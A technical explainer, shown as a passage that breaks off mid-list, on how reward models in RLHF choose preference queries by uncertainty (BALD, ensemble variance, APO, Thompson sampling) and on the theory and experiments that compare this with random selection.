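# Uncertainty-driven preference queries as a test of reward-model uncertainty

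## What is tested when a reward model chooses its own questions

A reward model is a machine-learning model, trained on human comparisons, that scores another system's outputs by how much people would prefer them. These outputs may be chatbot replies, article summaries or a few seconds of a simulated robot's movement. Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary, but most people can say which of two summaries is better, so the reward model learns to score outputs from many such answers. Developers then use the scores to train the system, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as a two-phase loop in which developers fit the reward model to the answers collected so far, then train the system (the "policy") to score well.

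Preference queries are expensive because people have to answer them. Each query asks a labeller which of two outputs is better, and the answer carries at most one bit of information, as *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) points out. The time per answer varies a great deal. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors watched clips of one to two seconds and answered in three to five seconds. Text takes longer to compare. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) estimates that 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, would take over four years of full-time work.

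In active learning, the reward model's own uncertainty determines which pairs people label. If that uncertainty shows where the model errs, these labels correct more mistakes than labels on randomly chosen pairs would. Otherwise, random selection would work just as well, so researchers also test random selection and compare the results.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(A) for the score of output A. The probability that a labeller prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

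P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2.2 points gives about 0.9. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Only the gaps matter, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction.

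For each labelled pair, the training program computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores gave to the labeller's answer. The penalty is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 2.30 if it was 0.1, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. The training loss is the average penalty over all labelled pairs, and the program adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to reduce it. For text, the network normally starts as a pretrained language model. Gleave and Irving, for instance, replaced the last layer of such a model with one that outputs a single number, then trained the whole network on comparisons.

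### Two reasons for a prediction of 0.5

A reward model can predict 0.5 because people split evenly on a pair. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in people's answers, which more labels cannot remove. The model can also predict 0.5 because it has seen too few comparisons of that kind. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more labels can reduce.

Aleatoric uncertainty is large in this field. Labellers of text usually agree with each other 60% to 75% of the time, according to *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024). Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula to include a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

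A single reward model gives one probability, which doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The usual remedy is to train an ensemble of reward models with different random choices and use their disagreement as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Gleave and Irving started every member from the same language model but gave each its own randomly initialized last layer and its own random half of the data. The members should agree where the data settle a question, and their random differences should make them disagree where the data are thin. Neither is guaranteed, so the estimate needs testing.

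A small example shows what an ensemble adds. Take four summaries of one post. A and B make the same points in different words. C and D differ in tone, which labellers have hardly judged so far. Three ensemble members give these probabilities:

- A preferred to B: 0.5, 0.5, 0.5
- C preferred to D: 0.1, 0.5, 0.9

The members' predictions average 0.5 in both rows. Every member predicts about even odds between A and B, but some predict that C will be preferred to D and others predict the reverse.

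Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, gave this difference a number. They used entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an answer is. For a yes-or-no answer with probability p it equals −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats (one bit) at p = 0.5 and falls to 0.325 at 0.1 or 0.9. Their measure, BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions:

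- A and B: 0.693 − 0.693 = 0
- C and D: 0.693 − (0.325 + 0.693 + 0.325)/3 = 0.693 − 0.448 = 0.245 nats

The 0.245 is an expected information gain, the amount by which one answer should reduce the uncertainty about which member is right. Suppose each member starts with a weight of one third. If the labeller prefers C, Bayes' rule moves the weights to 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60, and if the labeller prefers D, it moves them to the same values in reverse order. Either way, the entropy of the weights drops by 0.245, from 1.099 to 0.853. An answer about A and B leaves the weights unchanged, because all three members predicted it equally well. The equivalence holds in general, which makes the method practical, because the entropy of a belief over a large network's parameters is hard to compute, while the entropy of a yes-or-no answer takes one line.

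*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods, describes the same split for variance. A fair coin toss has a variance of 0.25. For A and B, all of it is aleatoric. For C and D, 0.107 is disagreement between members (epistemic) and 0.143 is the noise the members predict (aleatoric).

### Rules for picking the next query

An acquisition function uses uncertainty estimates to choose the next query. Four such functions cover most of the experiments.

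| Acquisition function | Picks | Score of A–B | Score of C–D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | the average prediction nearest 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | tie |
| Ensemble variance | the widest spread of members' probabilities | 0 | 0.107 | C–D |
| BALD | the largest expected information gain | 0 | 0.245 | C–D |
| Thompson sampling | the favourite outputs of randomly drawn members | none | none | depends on the scores and the draw |

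Least confidence needs no ensemble, and there are reasonable arguments for it. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the intuition that near-ties are the most ambiguous pairs and therefore informative. The logistic curve is also steepest where two scores are equal, so an answer there is most sensitive to a small gap between them. But the rule cannot distinguish a pair on which people disagree from a pair on which data are missing. If the C–D probabilities were changed to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, least confidence would pick A–B, because the C–D average would move to 0.57. Houlsby and colleagues describe the consequence in classification, where a rule based on total entropy keeps returning to points near the decision boundary or in the noisiest regions.

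A related rule, which scores each pair by the average entropy of the members' predictions, does worse on the example. It gives A–B 0.693 and C–D 0.448, so it selects A–B, from which the ensemble has nothing to learn. Kaufmann and colleagues note that average entropy generally measures the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and that the pairs it selects are the hardest for a person to answer.

Christiano and colleagues used ensemble variance in 2017, and Zhou and Biyik still call ensemble disagreement the most common uncertainty-based rule. It usually ranks pairs much as BALD does, though BALD gives more weight to a given spread when the average prediction is close to 0 or 1. Because the scores have an arbitrary zero point, two members can agree on every pair while their raw scores differ by a constant, and the resulting spread can be mistaken for uncertainty. *RewardUQ* deals with this by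 pulling each member's scores towards zero during training. Taking the spread over probabilities, as in the table, avoids the problem.

Thompson sampling, as *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) explains it, instead draws a single plausible hypothesis and acts as if it were true. With an ensemble, that means drawing a member at random and taking the output it scores highest. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used a double version, in which the labeller compares the top-scoring outputs from two random draws. Suppose one member scores C at −1.1 and D at +1.1, another has them reversed, and every other score is zero. If those two members are drawn, the labeller compares C with D. Now add five points to both A and B for every member. The probabilities within A–B and within C–D stay the same and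 BALD still picks C–D, but every draw now favours A or B, so C and D never come up. Dwaracherla and colleagues count this as an advantage, since there is little point in refining the score of a response already known to be poor. But it also means that Thompson sampling draws on uncertainty about which output is best and leaves the rest of the model's uncertainty largely untested.

### Where the queries come from, and what they compete with

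In pool-based selection, the program chooses queries from a fixed set of existing pairs. Often people have already labelled the whole set, and the experiment hides each answer until the acquisition function picks that pair. The main advantage of this design, and the reason Melo and colleagues give for using it, is that the answers come from real people. However, the acquisition function can only pick pairs that are already in the pool. Gleave and Irving warn that a pool may therefore understate the benefit of active learning, since newly generated pairs could be more informative.

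Online querying removes that limit. The program generates new outputs from the current model and chooses which of them to ask about. Dwaracherla and colleagues had a language model write 100 candidate responses to each prompt, which makes 4,950 possible pairs, and used their acquisition function to choose one pair. Because the responses were new, there were no existing human answers to use, so they simulated the labeller with a larger reward model fitted to human data. Researchers running online experiments commonly give up real answers in this way so that they can choose questions freely.

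The random baseline uses the same training and label budget but chooses its queries at random. When queries come from a pool, this means drawing pairs from the pool at random. Online, it means sampling two responses from the model without further selection, which Dwaracherla and colleagues call passive exploration and describe as standard practice. The equal budget is essential, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) likewise tests whether active selection yields consistent gains over random choice under matched budgets. Random choice is a stronger baseline than it sounds because it gives a representative sample of the pairs, usually the same kind of sample on which the reward model will later be judged, whereas any acquisition function skews the training data towards the pairs it scores highly.

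### The inference from labels to uncertainty

If high uncertainty marks the pairs on which the reward model is likely to be wrong because it lacks data, then labeling those pairs should reduce its error on unseen comparisons faster than labeling the same number of random pairs. If the uncertainty is unrelated to error, labeling them should give no such advantage. This test needs only labels, whereas a direct check would compare the predicted probability for each pair with the true one, which a person's single answer doesn't reveal. Gleave and Irving note that active learning is widely used to evaluate uncertainty estimates.

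Uncertainty-driven queries can fail to beat random choice even when the uncertainty estimates are sound. Gleave and Irving give two possible reasons: the acquisition function may make poor use of the estimates, or the pairs may all be about equally informative, in which case no rule could beat random choice. Batching is a third possible reason. BALD assumes that the model learns from each answer before the next choice, but large-scale labelling is done in batches. If the pool held ten near-copies of C–D, each would score 0.245 and all ten could enter one batch, even though the first answer would make most of the others redundant. Melo and colleagues attribute some earlier disappointing results to this redundancy.

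An acquisition function may improve results simply by steering the labeller towards better outputs. Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore also tested Boltzmann exploration, which favours responses with high predicted scores and uses no uncertainty estimate. Only the margin over a method of this kind is evidence about the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

The test also matters to some safety researchers, who hope for AI systems that defer, leaving a decision to a human because they are unsure what the human wants. The best-known model of this is the off-switch game, in which such a machine has reason to let a person turn it off. Deference is hard to measure, because someone has to set up a decision worth handing over and know what the right decision would have been. It is easier to count queries and plot their effect on error. Both deference and useful queries depend on uncertainty that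 rises where the system's estimate of human wishes is wrong. There is also a link in the literature, since Christiano and colleagues describe their setup as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a two-player game in which a robot tries to maximise a human's reward function, with the human limited to stating preferences. A reward model whose uncertainty can't pick useful questions would be a poor basis for deciding when to defer. But picking useful questions doesn't show that a system will defer when it should, because a labelling experiment never gives it the option of going ahead without an answer.

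### Reading the result

Researchers measure the outcome in three main ways. Held-out accuracy is the share of unseen comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the output that the labeller preferred. Log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labellers' actual answers, so it also depends on whether the model predicted 0.6 when it should have predicted 0.9. Always predicting 0.5 gives −0.693, and many papers plot the value without its minus sign, so that lower is better. The win rate of the trained policy is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its response to a reference model's, though *RewardUQ* uses "win rate" for held-out accuracy. In games and simulated robotics, where a true score exists, researchers can report that instead.

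These measures can give different results. Accuracy weights every held-out pair equally, while a policy depends on the scores of the outputs it is likely to produce. Thompson sampling uses its labels on promising outputs, so it could improve the policy while barely changing the accuracy.

Researchers plot their chosen performance measure against the number of labels, with one learning curve for the acquisition function and one for the random baseline. Label saving is the horizontal gap between the curves, as a share of the labels the random baseline needs to reach the same performance. If random queries reach 70% accuracy after 12,000 labels and BALD gets there after 8,000, the saving is 1 − 8,000/12,000, or 33%.

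The label saving depends on the accuracy level at which it is measured. With the same two methods, random queries might reach 65% after 3,000 labels and BALD after 2,700, a saving of only 10%. Dwaracherla and colleagues avoid choosing a single level by plotting the number of queries one method needs against the number another needs, at every level of performance. When the curves are flat, a large label saving can also correspond to a negligible gain in accuracy. If random queries take 12,000 labels to reach 70% and another 12,000 to reach 70.5%, then a method that reaches 70.5% after 12,000 labels saves 50% of the labels but is only half a percentage point more accurate than random queries at 12,000 labels.

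## Theory: when targeted questions should need fewer labels

Suppose we know everything about a labeller's preferences except how many extra words they will accept for one more fact in a summary. Each preference query offers two summaries of the same post, one of which has the extra fact and between 0 and 100 extra words. The labeller always picks the longer summary if the number of extra words is below a fixed threshold, and the shorter one otherwise. A program can find the threshold by bisection. It first offers 50 extra words, then 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the remaining range. Seven labels narrow the range from 100 words to 0.8, which locates the threshold to within a word. If the program instead draws the number of extra words at random, it needs about 100 labels to get a draw within a word of the threshold.

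The gap widens as the required precision increases. Locating the threshold to within a tenth of a word takes ten labels by bisection and about 1,000 at random. In general, reaching an error of ε takes about log₂(1/ε) labels by bisection and about 1/ε at random. Each bisection query is the question where the program's prediction is nearest 0.5, so the least-confidence rule would choose the same questions.

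Real labellers disagree, so one answer doesn't settle a pair. If a share p of people prefers one output, the share observed among n labellers has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p to be two standard errors from a tie, n must be at least 4p(1 − p)/(p − 0.5)². That is about 2 labels when people split 90/10, 12 at 75/25, 96 at 60/40 and 396 at 55/45. Bisection selects the pairs that need the most labels, because people split more evenly the closer a query is to the threshold. A rule that seeks near-ties can therefore use hundreds of labels on a single pair. The benefit is small, because a reward model that gets a 55/45 pair wrong still agrees with 45% of people.

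### How the gain depends on the final error

Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, worked out how much of the advantage remains when there is noise. They studied logistic regression, which has the same form as a Bradley-Terry reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Their acquisition function was uncertainty sampling, an older name for least confidence. They measured its benefit as data efficiency, the number of randomly chosen labels needed to reach a given error divided by the number of actively chosen labels needed to reach the same error. A data efficiency of 2 means that active selection needs half as many labels.

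Their argument rests on how much information one answer gives about the model's weights. This is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a tie, 0.09 at 90/10 and 0.01 at 99/1. It is 0.25 for each answer collected by uncertainty sampling, while for random sampling it averages to its mean over the data. The data efficiency of uncertainty sampling is roughly 0.25 divided by that mean.

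This is consistent with the 396 labels for a 55/45 split, because those labels settle one pair by itself. In logistic regression all pairs share the same weights, so an answer about one near-tie also helps to place the others. Noise reduces the gain for a different reason. Skipping pairs with predictable answers saves many labels in clean data, where most random pairs are of this kind, but noisy data has few such pairs to skip.

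If the model is calibrated, the average of p(1 − p) lies between half the final error rate and the full rate. Under some symmetry conditions, the data efficiency is then between 1/(4 × error) and 1/(2 × error). That is 25 to 50 for a classifier that ends up with 1% error, 2.5 to 5 at 10% error, and at most 1.7 at 30% error. The proof covers a simplified two-stage version of the rule, in the limit of many labels and a much larger pool.

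The experiments fit this pattern. On 21 public datasets, Mussmann and Liang found a correlation of 0.79 between data efficiency and the inverse of the final error, and data efficiency was at least 3 wherever the error was below 10%. They had excluded four datasets with unusual behaviour, including two on which active learning beat a model trained on all the data. In a simulation with two well-separated clusters of points, about 200 chosen labels gave the same error as 1,000 random ones. When the clusters overlapped so much that even the best classifier would misclassify a fifth of the points, data efficiency stayed below 1.1. They also cite image-recognition results from deep networks, where data efficiency was 6 at 1% error, 2 at 10% and 1 at 35%.

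Preference data are relatively noisy. Two people who answer independently disagree about a pair with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average of p(1 − p) is half the rate of disagreement. Melo and colleagues report 60% to 75% agreement, which puts that average between 0.125 and 0.2. This implies a data efficiency between 1.25 and 2, or a label saving of 20% to 50%. These figures assume a reward model that predicts exactly how labellers split on every pair. A cruder but calibrated model has less to gain because its predictions are closer to 0.5. Mussmann and Liang suggest labelling at random until the test error falls below 10% and then switching to uncertainty sampling. A reward model's test error would never fall that low, because labellers disagree too often.

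### What random questions can miss

Besides seeking near-ties, as in the calculation above, targeted questions can help when some kinds of comparison are so rare that a random sample may contain none of them. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) built a method called APO on this idea in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*. They assume that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and that each response has a known, fixed list of features, such as the numbers in the last layer of a pretrained language model. The score is a weighted sum of these features, and only the weights are unknown.

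Under these assumptions, epistemic uncertainty has a formula, so APO needs no ensemble. Let z be the difference between the features of the two responses in a pair. APO keeps a matrix H that adds up the feature differences of all past queries, each weighted by p(1 − p), and computes each candidate pair's uncertainty as √(zᵀH⁻¹z). In the simplest case, each query concerns one feature, and the uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of earlier queries about that feature. After 100 queries about tone and 4 about accuracy, a pair that differs in accuracy is about five times as uncertain as one that differs in tone. APO queries the most uncertain pair across all prompts.

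Das and colleagues prove an upper bound on the suboptimality gap, which is the difference in true score between the best response and the one the policy picks, on the prompt where that difference is largest. The bound holds with high probability and, apart from logarithmic factors, shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of labels, so four times as many labels roughly halve it. The bound also grows with the square root of κ, which is large when some comparisons are very lopsided, because near-unanimous answers reveal little about how far apart the two responses' scores are. If scores can differ by 5 points, κ is about 150 and the bound is about 12 times larger than with κ at 1.

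They also prove, with a constructed example, that choosing prompts at random can fail. The example has 10,000 prompts with two responses each. For 9,999 of them, the better response has one unit more of the first feature and the same amount of the second. For the last prompt, the better response has half a unit less of the first feature and 0.87 units more of the second. People are almost unanimous on every prompt. A learner that gets labels for 100 random prompts has at least a 98% chance of missing the last prompt and getting only labels that favour the first feature. It then gives that feature all the weight and picks the wrong response for the last prompt. One query of each kind would have been enough to recover the true weights.

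This theorem shows only that such a problem exists when labels are much scarcer than prompts. It doesn't establish how common such problems are. The suboptimality gap also measures only the worst prompt. The random learner in the example is right on 99.99% of prompts, so its failure would barely affect held-out accuracy.

Das and colleagues found much larger gains in their experiments than the noise calculation would suggest for human preferences. In the first experiment, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, completed IMDb film reviews, and the more positive completion counted as preferred. A reward model trained on 5% of the 5,000 pairs, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on 40% chosen at random, so APO needed at least 87% fewer labels. They then trained one policy on a reward model from 10% of the pairs chosen by APO, and another on a reward model from 40% chosen at random.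 The APO policy won 60% of the comparisons.

But a pretrained sentiment classifier, not a person, answered all of these queries. It always chose the completion with the higher probability of being positive, and it also scored the trained policies. Its answers contain no disagreement, so this is close to the noiseless case, where theory predicts the largest reduction in labels.

The second experiment used dialogues from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset (HH), a public collection of human comparisons of chatbot replies. The APO policy again won 60:40. Das and colleagues used a reward model with seven billion parameters in place of the true reward, both to judge the final responses and to sort the pairs by difficulty. They then built a training pool in which 56% of the pairs were near-ties, compared with about 43% in the sorted data, and they note that random selection is more likely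 to do badly in such a setting. The result shows that APO can work on a pool with many hard pairs, but its advantage on an ordinary pool is probably smaller.

### Which way a preference goes

APO measures how uncertain the score gap is and ignores how large the gap seems to be. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* starts from the objection that a very uncertain gap may already be settled for practical purposes. If the whole confidence interval lies above zero, the reward model knows which response people prefer, even if it doesn't know by how much. The paper therefore defines a pair's remaining uncertainty as the margin of error minus the size of the estimated gap. Three invented pairs show the difference:

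| Pair | Estimated score gap | Margin of error | Remaining uncertainty | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | ±1.0 | −1.0 | APO |
| 2 | 0.2 | ±0.5 | 0.3 | the greedy rule |
| 3 | 0.05 | ±0.1 | 0.05 | least confidence |

The greedy rule, which queries the pair with the most remaining uncertainty, can need far fewer labels than APO. Suppose there are d independent features, with one pair for each, and every true gap is 1 except one small gap ε. APO spreads its labels almost evenly, so every pair gets as many as the hardest pair needs, and the total grows as d/ε². The greedy rule stops querying a pair once the sign of its gap is clear, so its total grows as d + 1/ε². With 100 features and a small gap of 0.1, APO needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

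The main theorem in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* concerns a more elaborate algorithm that aims to get the sign of every pair right with a chosen probability. The number of labels it needs depends on the particular set of pairs, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. The leading term is the largest value, over all pairs, of the squared uncertainty divided by the squared gap, under the best possible division of labels. Halving a pair's gap therefore quadruples the number of labels it needs, just as in the calculation for a single pair with noisy answers. The paper also proves a lower bound on the number of labels any reliable strategy needs. The leading term is within a factor of 1.2 of the matching quantity in the lower bound if no true gap exceeds 2, and within a factor of 19 if gaps go up to 5. The algorithm's full bound also includes logarithmic factors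 and some further terms.

To get this guarantee, the algorithm must ask all its questions again at the end and fit the final reward model to the new answers, because the confidence bound doesn't hold for questions chosen based on earlier answers. The theorem also requires that no true gap be zero. When people are evenly divided on a pair, the remaining uncertainty never reaches zero, and the algorithm keeps requesting labels for that pair, even though neither prediction would be a mistake.

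The tests on HH used stored labels from people, which makes them better evidence about human preferences than the tests on film reviews. A frozen Gemma 2 language model supplied the features, and each method chose pairs in batches of 50. Over 50 runs with different random splits of the data, the greedy rule had higher average held-out accuracy than random choice, least confidence, APO and two other methods. Least confidence did poorly at first but nearly caught up later. All 50 runs used the same set of labels, so averaging them reduces noise from the random splits but not any noise from the labelling.

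A second test checked whether the more accurate reward models also choose better responses. Another language model wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, each reward model selected the response it scored highest, and two larger reward models judged the selections. The results favoured the greedy rule over all five alternatives at each of three label budgets, though some confidence intervals included zero. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* reports each gain as a percentage of the alternative's own improvement over picking a response at random, so a large percentage may be a small difference in quality. It leaves open how improvements in the reward model carry over to a language model trained with it.

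Near-ties can make least-confidence selection perform badly, as a simulation with 100 pairs showed. In 40 of the pairs, the two options were nearly tied and differed in almost the same direction from pair to pair. Least-confidence selection kept selecting these pairs, which gave little information about other directions, and it established far fewer preferences than any other method, including random choice.

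### Uncertainty that matters to the policy

In online querying, people compare responses produced by the policy, so better questions require a policy that produces responses that are informative to compare. Many methods are optimistic, meaning they treat uncertain responses as if they were as good as the data allow. The policy then produces those responses, and the labels show whether they are that good. This works well when each trial returns a score. But a preference query returns only a comparison, and *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that some optimistic methods can then keep producing uninformative comparisons for a very long time.

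Their first example has three possible responses, one with a true reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. The algorithm, VPO, samples two responses from the current policy and asks a labeller to compare them. Suppose the good response isn't sampled in the first round. VPO then has no data on how the two poor responses compare with it, so optimism makes both look potentially much better than the good one. The policy moves almost entirely to the poor responses, and from then on the labeller compares them with each other. Those comparisons don't reduce the uncertainty that made the poor responses attractive.

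How long this lasts depends on the largest possible reward, r_max, and on β, the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to the language model it started from. Li and Yan show that, with a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays at least half a point below the best achievable value for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds. If r_max is 1 and β is 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, worked best with β around 0.01 to 0.02. With the same r_max and β at 0.02, the number of rounds exceeds 10²¹.

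Comparing each new response with one from the starting model, as XPO and SELM do, can also fail, as the second example shows. If the starting model nearly always gives a terrible response, almost any new response will beat it, so the labels never show which of two good responses is better. The bound for this example is weaker, with a probability of at least 1/64 and a loss of at least 0.01 per round, but the problem can again persist for exponentially many rounds.

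In the first example, the algorithm correctly estimates that the reward gap between the poor responses and the good one is uncertain, but it asks about a different gap. The better target is uncertainty about the reward differences that would change the policy. Li and Yan therefore have the labeller compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. They also measure optimism relative to the previous policy. Both choices are meant to make each question address the uncertainty that moved the policy. They prove that the total loss then grows more slowly than the number of rounds and only polynomially in the other quantities. The proof covers a fixed list of responses without prompts.

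Uncertainty estimates may be unnecessary when the penalty is strong. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a policy that uses the current reward estimates as they are, with no bonus for uncertain responses. They proved that its total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and in simulations it performed about as well as optimistic methods. The penalty keeps some probability on every response the starting model could give, so the policy explores through ordinary random sampling.

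The bound from Wu and colleagues also contains a factor of exp(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 but about 22,000 when β is 0.1. With the weak penalties common in practice, the guarantee is too loose to show that uncertainty is unnecessary. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps the bonus but derives it from the comparisons collected so far, making it largest for the kinds of response they hardly cover. It reports improvements over strong online methods on several benchmarks.

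### Assumptions that fail for language models

The guarantees for APO and for *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* assume that the features stay fixed. Developers usually train the whole network, as Gleave and Irving did, which changes the features with every update. The matrix H records past questions in terms of the old features, so it no longer describes what the new model has learned. The HH experiments avoided this by freezing the language model and training only the final layer. The theory therefore still applies to them, but they tested a more limited reward model than most developers would use.

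A linear reward also requires that the features contain whatever people care about. Suppose labellers prefer a formal tone in legal advice and an informal one in messages of condolence, but the features record only how formal a response is. After 50 answers of each kind, the model would give formality no weight. Its uncertainty would also be low, because in the practical version of APO the uncertainty depends on which questions people have answered, not on what they said. More labels would reduce the uncertainty further without correcting the mistake, and a system that deferred only when uncertainty was high would not defer on either kind of response.

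More flexible models reduce this problem but don't remove it. Das and colleagues extend their guarantee to general classes of preference function, and Wu and colleagues drop the Bradley-Terry formula. Both still assume that the true preferences belong to the class the learner searches, an assumption no one can check for a language model.

When the assumption fails, a model trained on targeted questions can stay worse than one trained on random pairs, however many labels people supply. Training on random pairs leads to the best overall fit that the model class allows, whereas training mostly on near-ties fits the near-ties and may produce different weights. Mussmann and Liang had to assume that the model is correct close to the decision boundary, because otherwise the two methods could converge to different error rates.

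## Experiments in games, simulated control and robotics

The best-known early evidence for uncertainty-driven preference queries comes from video games and simulated robots. Researchers trained small reward models from scratch, so the members of an ensemble started from entirely different random weights. Ensemble members fine-tuned from a single language model share nearly all their starting weights, and Gleave and Irving suspect that this leaves them too similar for their disagreement to be informative. Games and simulators also have a true score, which a program can use to answer preference queries instantly and to measure how well the trained policy performs. This makes comparisons with choosing queries at random easy to run.

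### The 2017 comparison with random queries

Christiano and colleagues trained policies on eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a cheetah-like robot run, and on seven Atari games. For the robotics tasks, each reward model was a network with two layers of 64 units. The program drew ten times as many pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour as it showed to the labeller. Three reward models, each trained on its own random sample of the answers, predicted which clip in each pair the labeller would prefer. The program then showed the labeller the pairs on which the three predictions had the highest variance.

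They tested what this selection contributed with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and leaves the rest in place. They replaced the selected pairs with random ones and compared the true scores of the resulting policies. Each robotics result averages five runs with 700 labels, and nearly every Atari result averages three runs with 5,500 labels. A simulated labeller answered every query by preferring the clip with the higher true score. Its answers contained no random errors, the case in which theory predicts the largest label saving.

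The results were mixed. Christiano and colleagues call their rule a "crude approximation" to the uncertainty and write that in some tasks it "actually impairs performance". They don't name or count these tasks in the text, and they show each task's results only as learning curves, without significance tests. Gleave and Irving later wrote that the method improved sample efficiency in "around three quarters" of the tasks and that performance varied a lot between environments. This estimate is compatible with the original wording, but it is presumably Gleave and Irving's own reading of the curves.

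Winning three quarters of 15 tasks, or about 11, is modest evidence that active selection is better. If the two ways of choosing queries were equally good and chance decided each task, active selection would win at least 11 about 6% of the time. The count also doesn't measure how large each win was.

The timing of the queries had a clearer effect. In another ablation, all the queries came from the beginning of training, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to very long rallies. The version with random queries didn't have this problem because its pairs came from the policy's behaviour throughout training, and sampling current behaviour requires no uncertainty estimate.

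Using fewer labels would also have saved little money. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels cost about $36, for five hours of work at the US minimum wage, and that computing cost about $25. Cutting the number of labels by a third would have saved about $12.

### Labellers who can declare a tie

Later work made the procedure more efficient. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) had the policy explore before the first query, rewarding it only for reaching unfamiliar states. An untrained policy moves at random, so its clips are hard to judge. Exploration gives the labeller more varied and coherent behaviour to compare. Besides random choice and ensemble variance, Lee and colleagues considered choosing the pairs with the highest entropy in the predicted answer, which amounts to least confidence.

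In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) used the PEBBLE algorithm to compare six selection rules on a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. The rules were random choice, ensemble variance, entropy, coverage (choosing pairs that differ as much as possible from one another), coverage combined with ensemble variance, and coverage combined with entropy. They ran each rule ten times, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 labels. Ensemble variance and entropy produced the policies with the highest true scores. The coverage-based rules did no better than random choice and took longer to compute.

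The entropy rule's success needs explaining, because the rule does not distinguish between sources of uncertainty. The simulated labeller may be part of the explanation. In one version of the test, it answered "equally good" whenever the true scores of two clips differed by less than a tenth of the current policy's average score over a clip of that length. The two uncertainty rules received more of these ties than the other rules but still led to better policies. Lee and colleagues infer that uncertain pairs give the reward model a lot of information.

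The option to declare a tie probably helped as well. A single answer of "equally good" indicates that two scores should be nearly equal, which would otherwise take many answers to establish. Datasets that record only which output a person preferred don't include such answers.

B-Pref also includes simulated labellers that give the wrong answer 10% of the time or sample their answers with Bradley-Terry probabilities. Policies often performed poorly with these labellers. But every run in that comparison chose its queries by ensemble disagreement, so it doesn't show whether the labellers would have reduced performance less with random queries. The comparison of the six rules covers only one robot task, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the effects of design choices depend on the task.

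### Questions that a person can answer

An older rule in robotics, called volume removal, gives each candidate reward function a weight. When the person answers a question, the robot multiplies each weight by the probability that the reward function assigned to that answer. The rule picks the question that should reduce the total weight the most, whichever answer the person gives. With two possible answers, this is the question whose average predicted probability is closest to 0.5.

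Under this rule, a robot could show the same movement twice. Every hypothesis gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so either answer removes half the total weight, which is the best possible score. But because the answer halves every weight, the robot's beliefs don't change.

Information gain avoids this. Zhou and Biyik take their version of the rule from *Asking Easy Questions*, a 2020 robotics paper by Bıyık and colleagues. It uses the same formula as BALD, which subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions. In robotics, this term measures how unpredictable the person's answer would be even if the robot knew exactly what the person wanted, so it is large when a question is hard to answer.

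Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses. The probability that the person prefers the first movement is 0.4 under one hypothesis and 0.6 under the other for one question, and 0.05 and 0.95 for another question. Both averages are 0.5, so volume removal gives the two questions the same score, but the information gain is 0.02 nats for the first question and 0.49 for the second. The robot is equally unsure of both answers, but under either hypothesis the person can reliably answer only the second question.

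The robot needs a sample of plausible reward functions to compute the information gain. Bıyık and colleagues used only simple reward models, such as weighted sums of features, for which such samples are easy to draw. Zhou and Biyik aimed to do the same with neural networks.

### Five uncertainty methods on twelve tasks

Zhou and Biyik compared five ways of representing the uncertainty of a reward model with two layers of 64 units:

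- **Deep ensemble:** five networks, each with its own starting weights and its own order of training data.
- **Dropout:** one network in which the program switches parts off at random, with a probability of 30%. Each random pattern gives a slightly different prediction.
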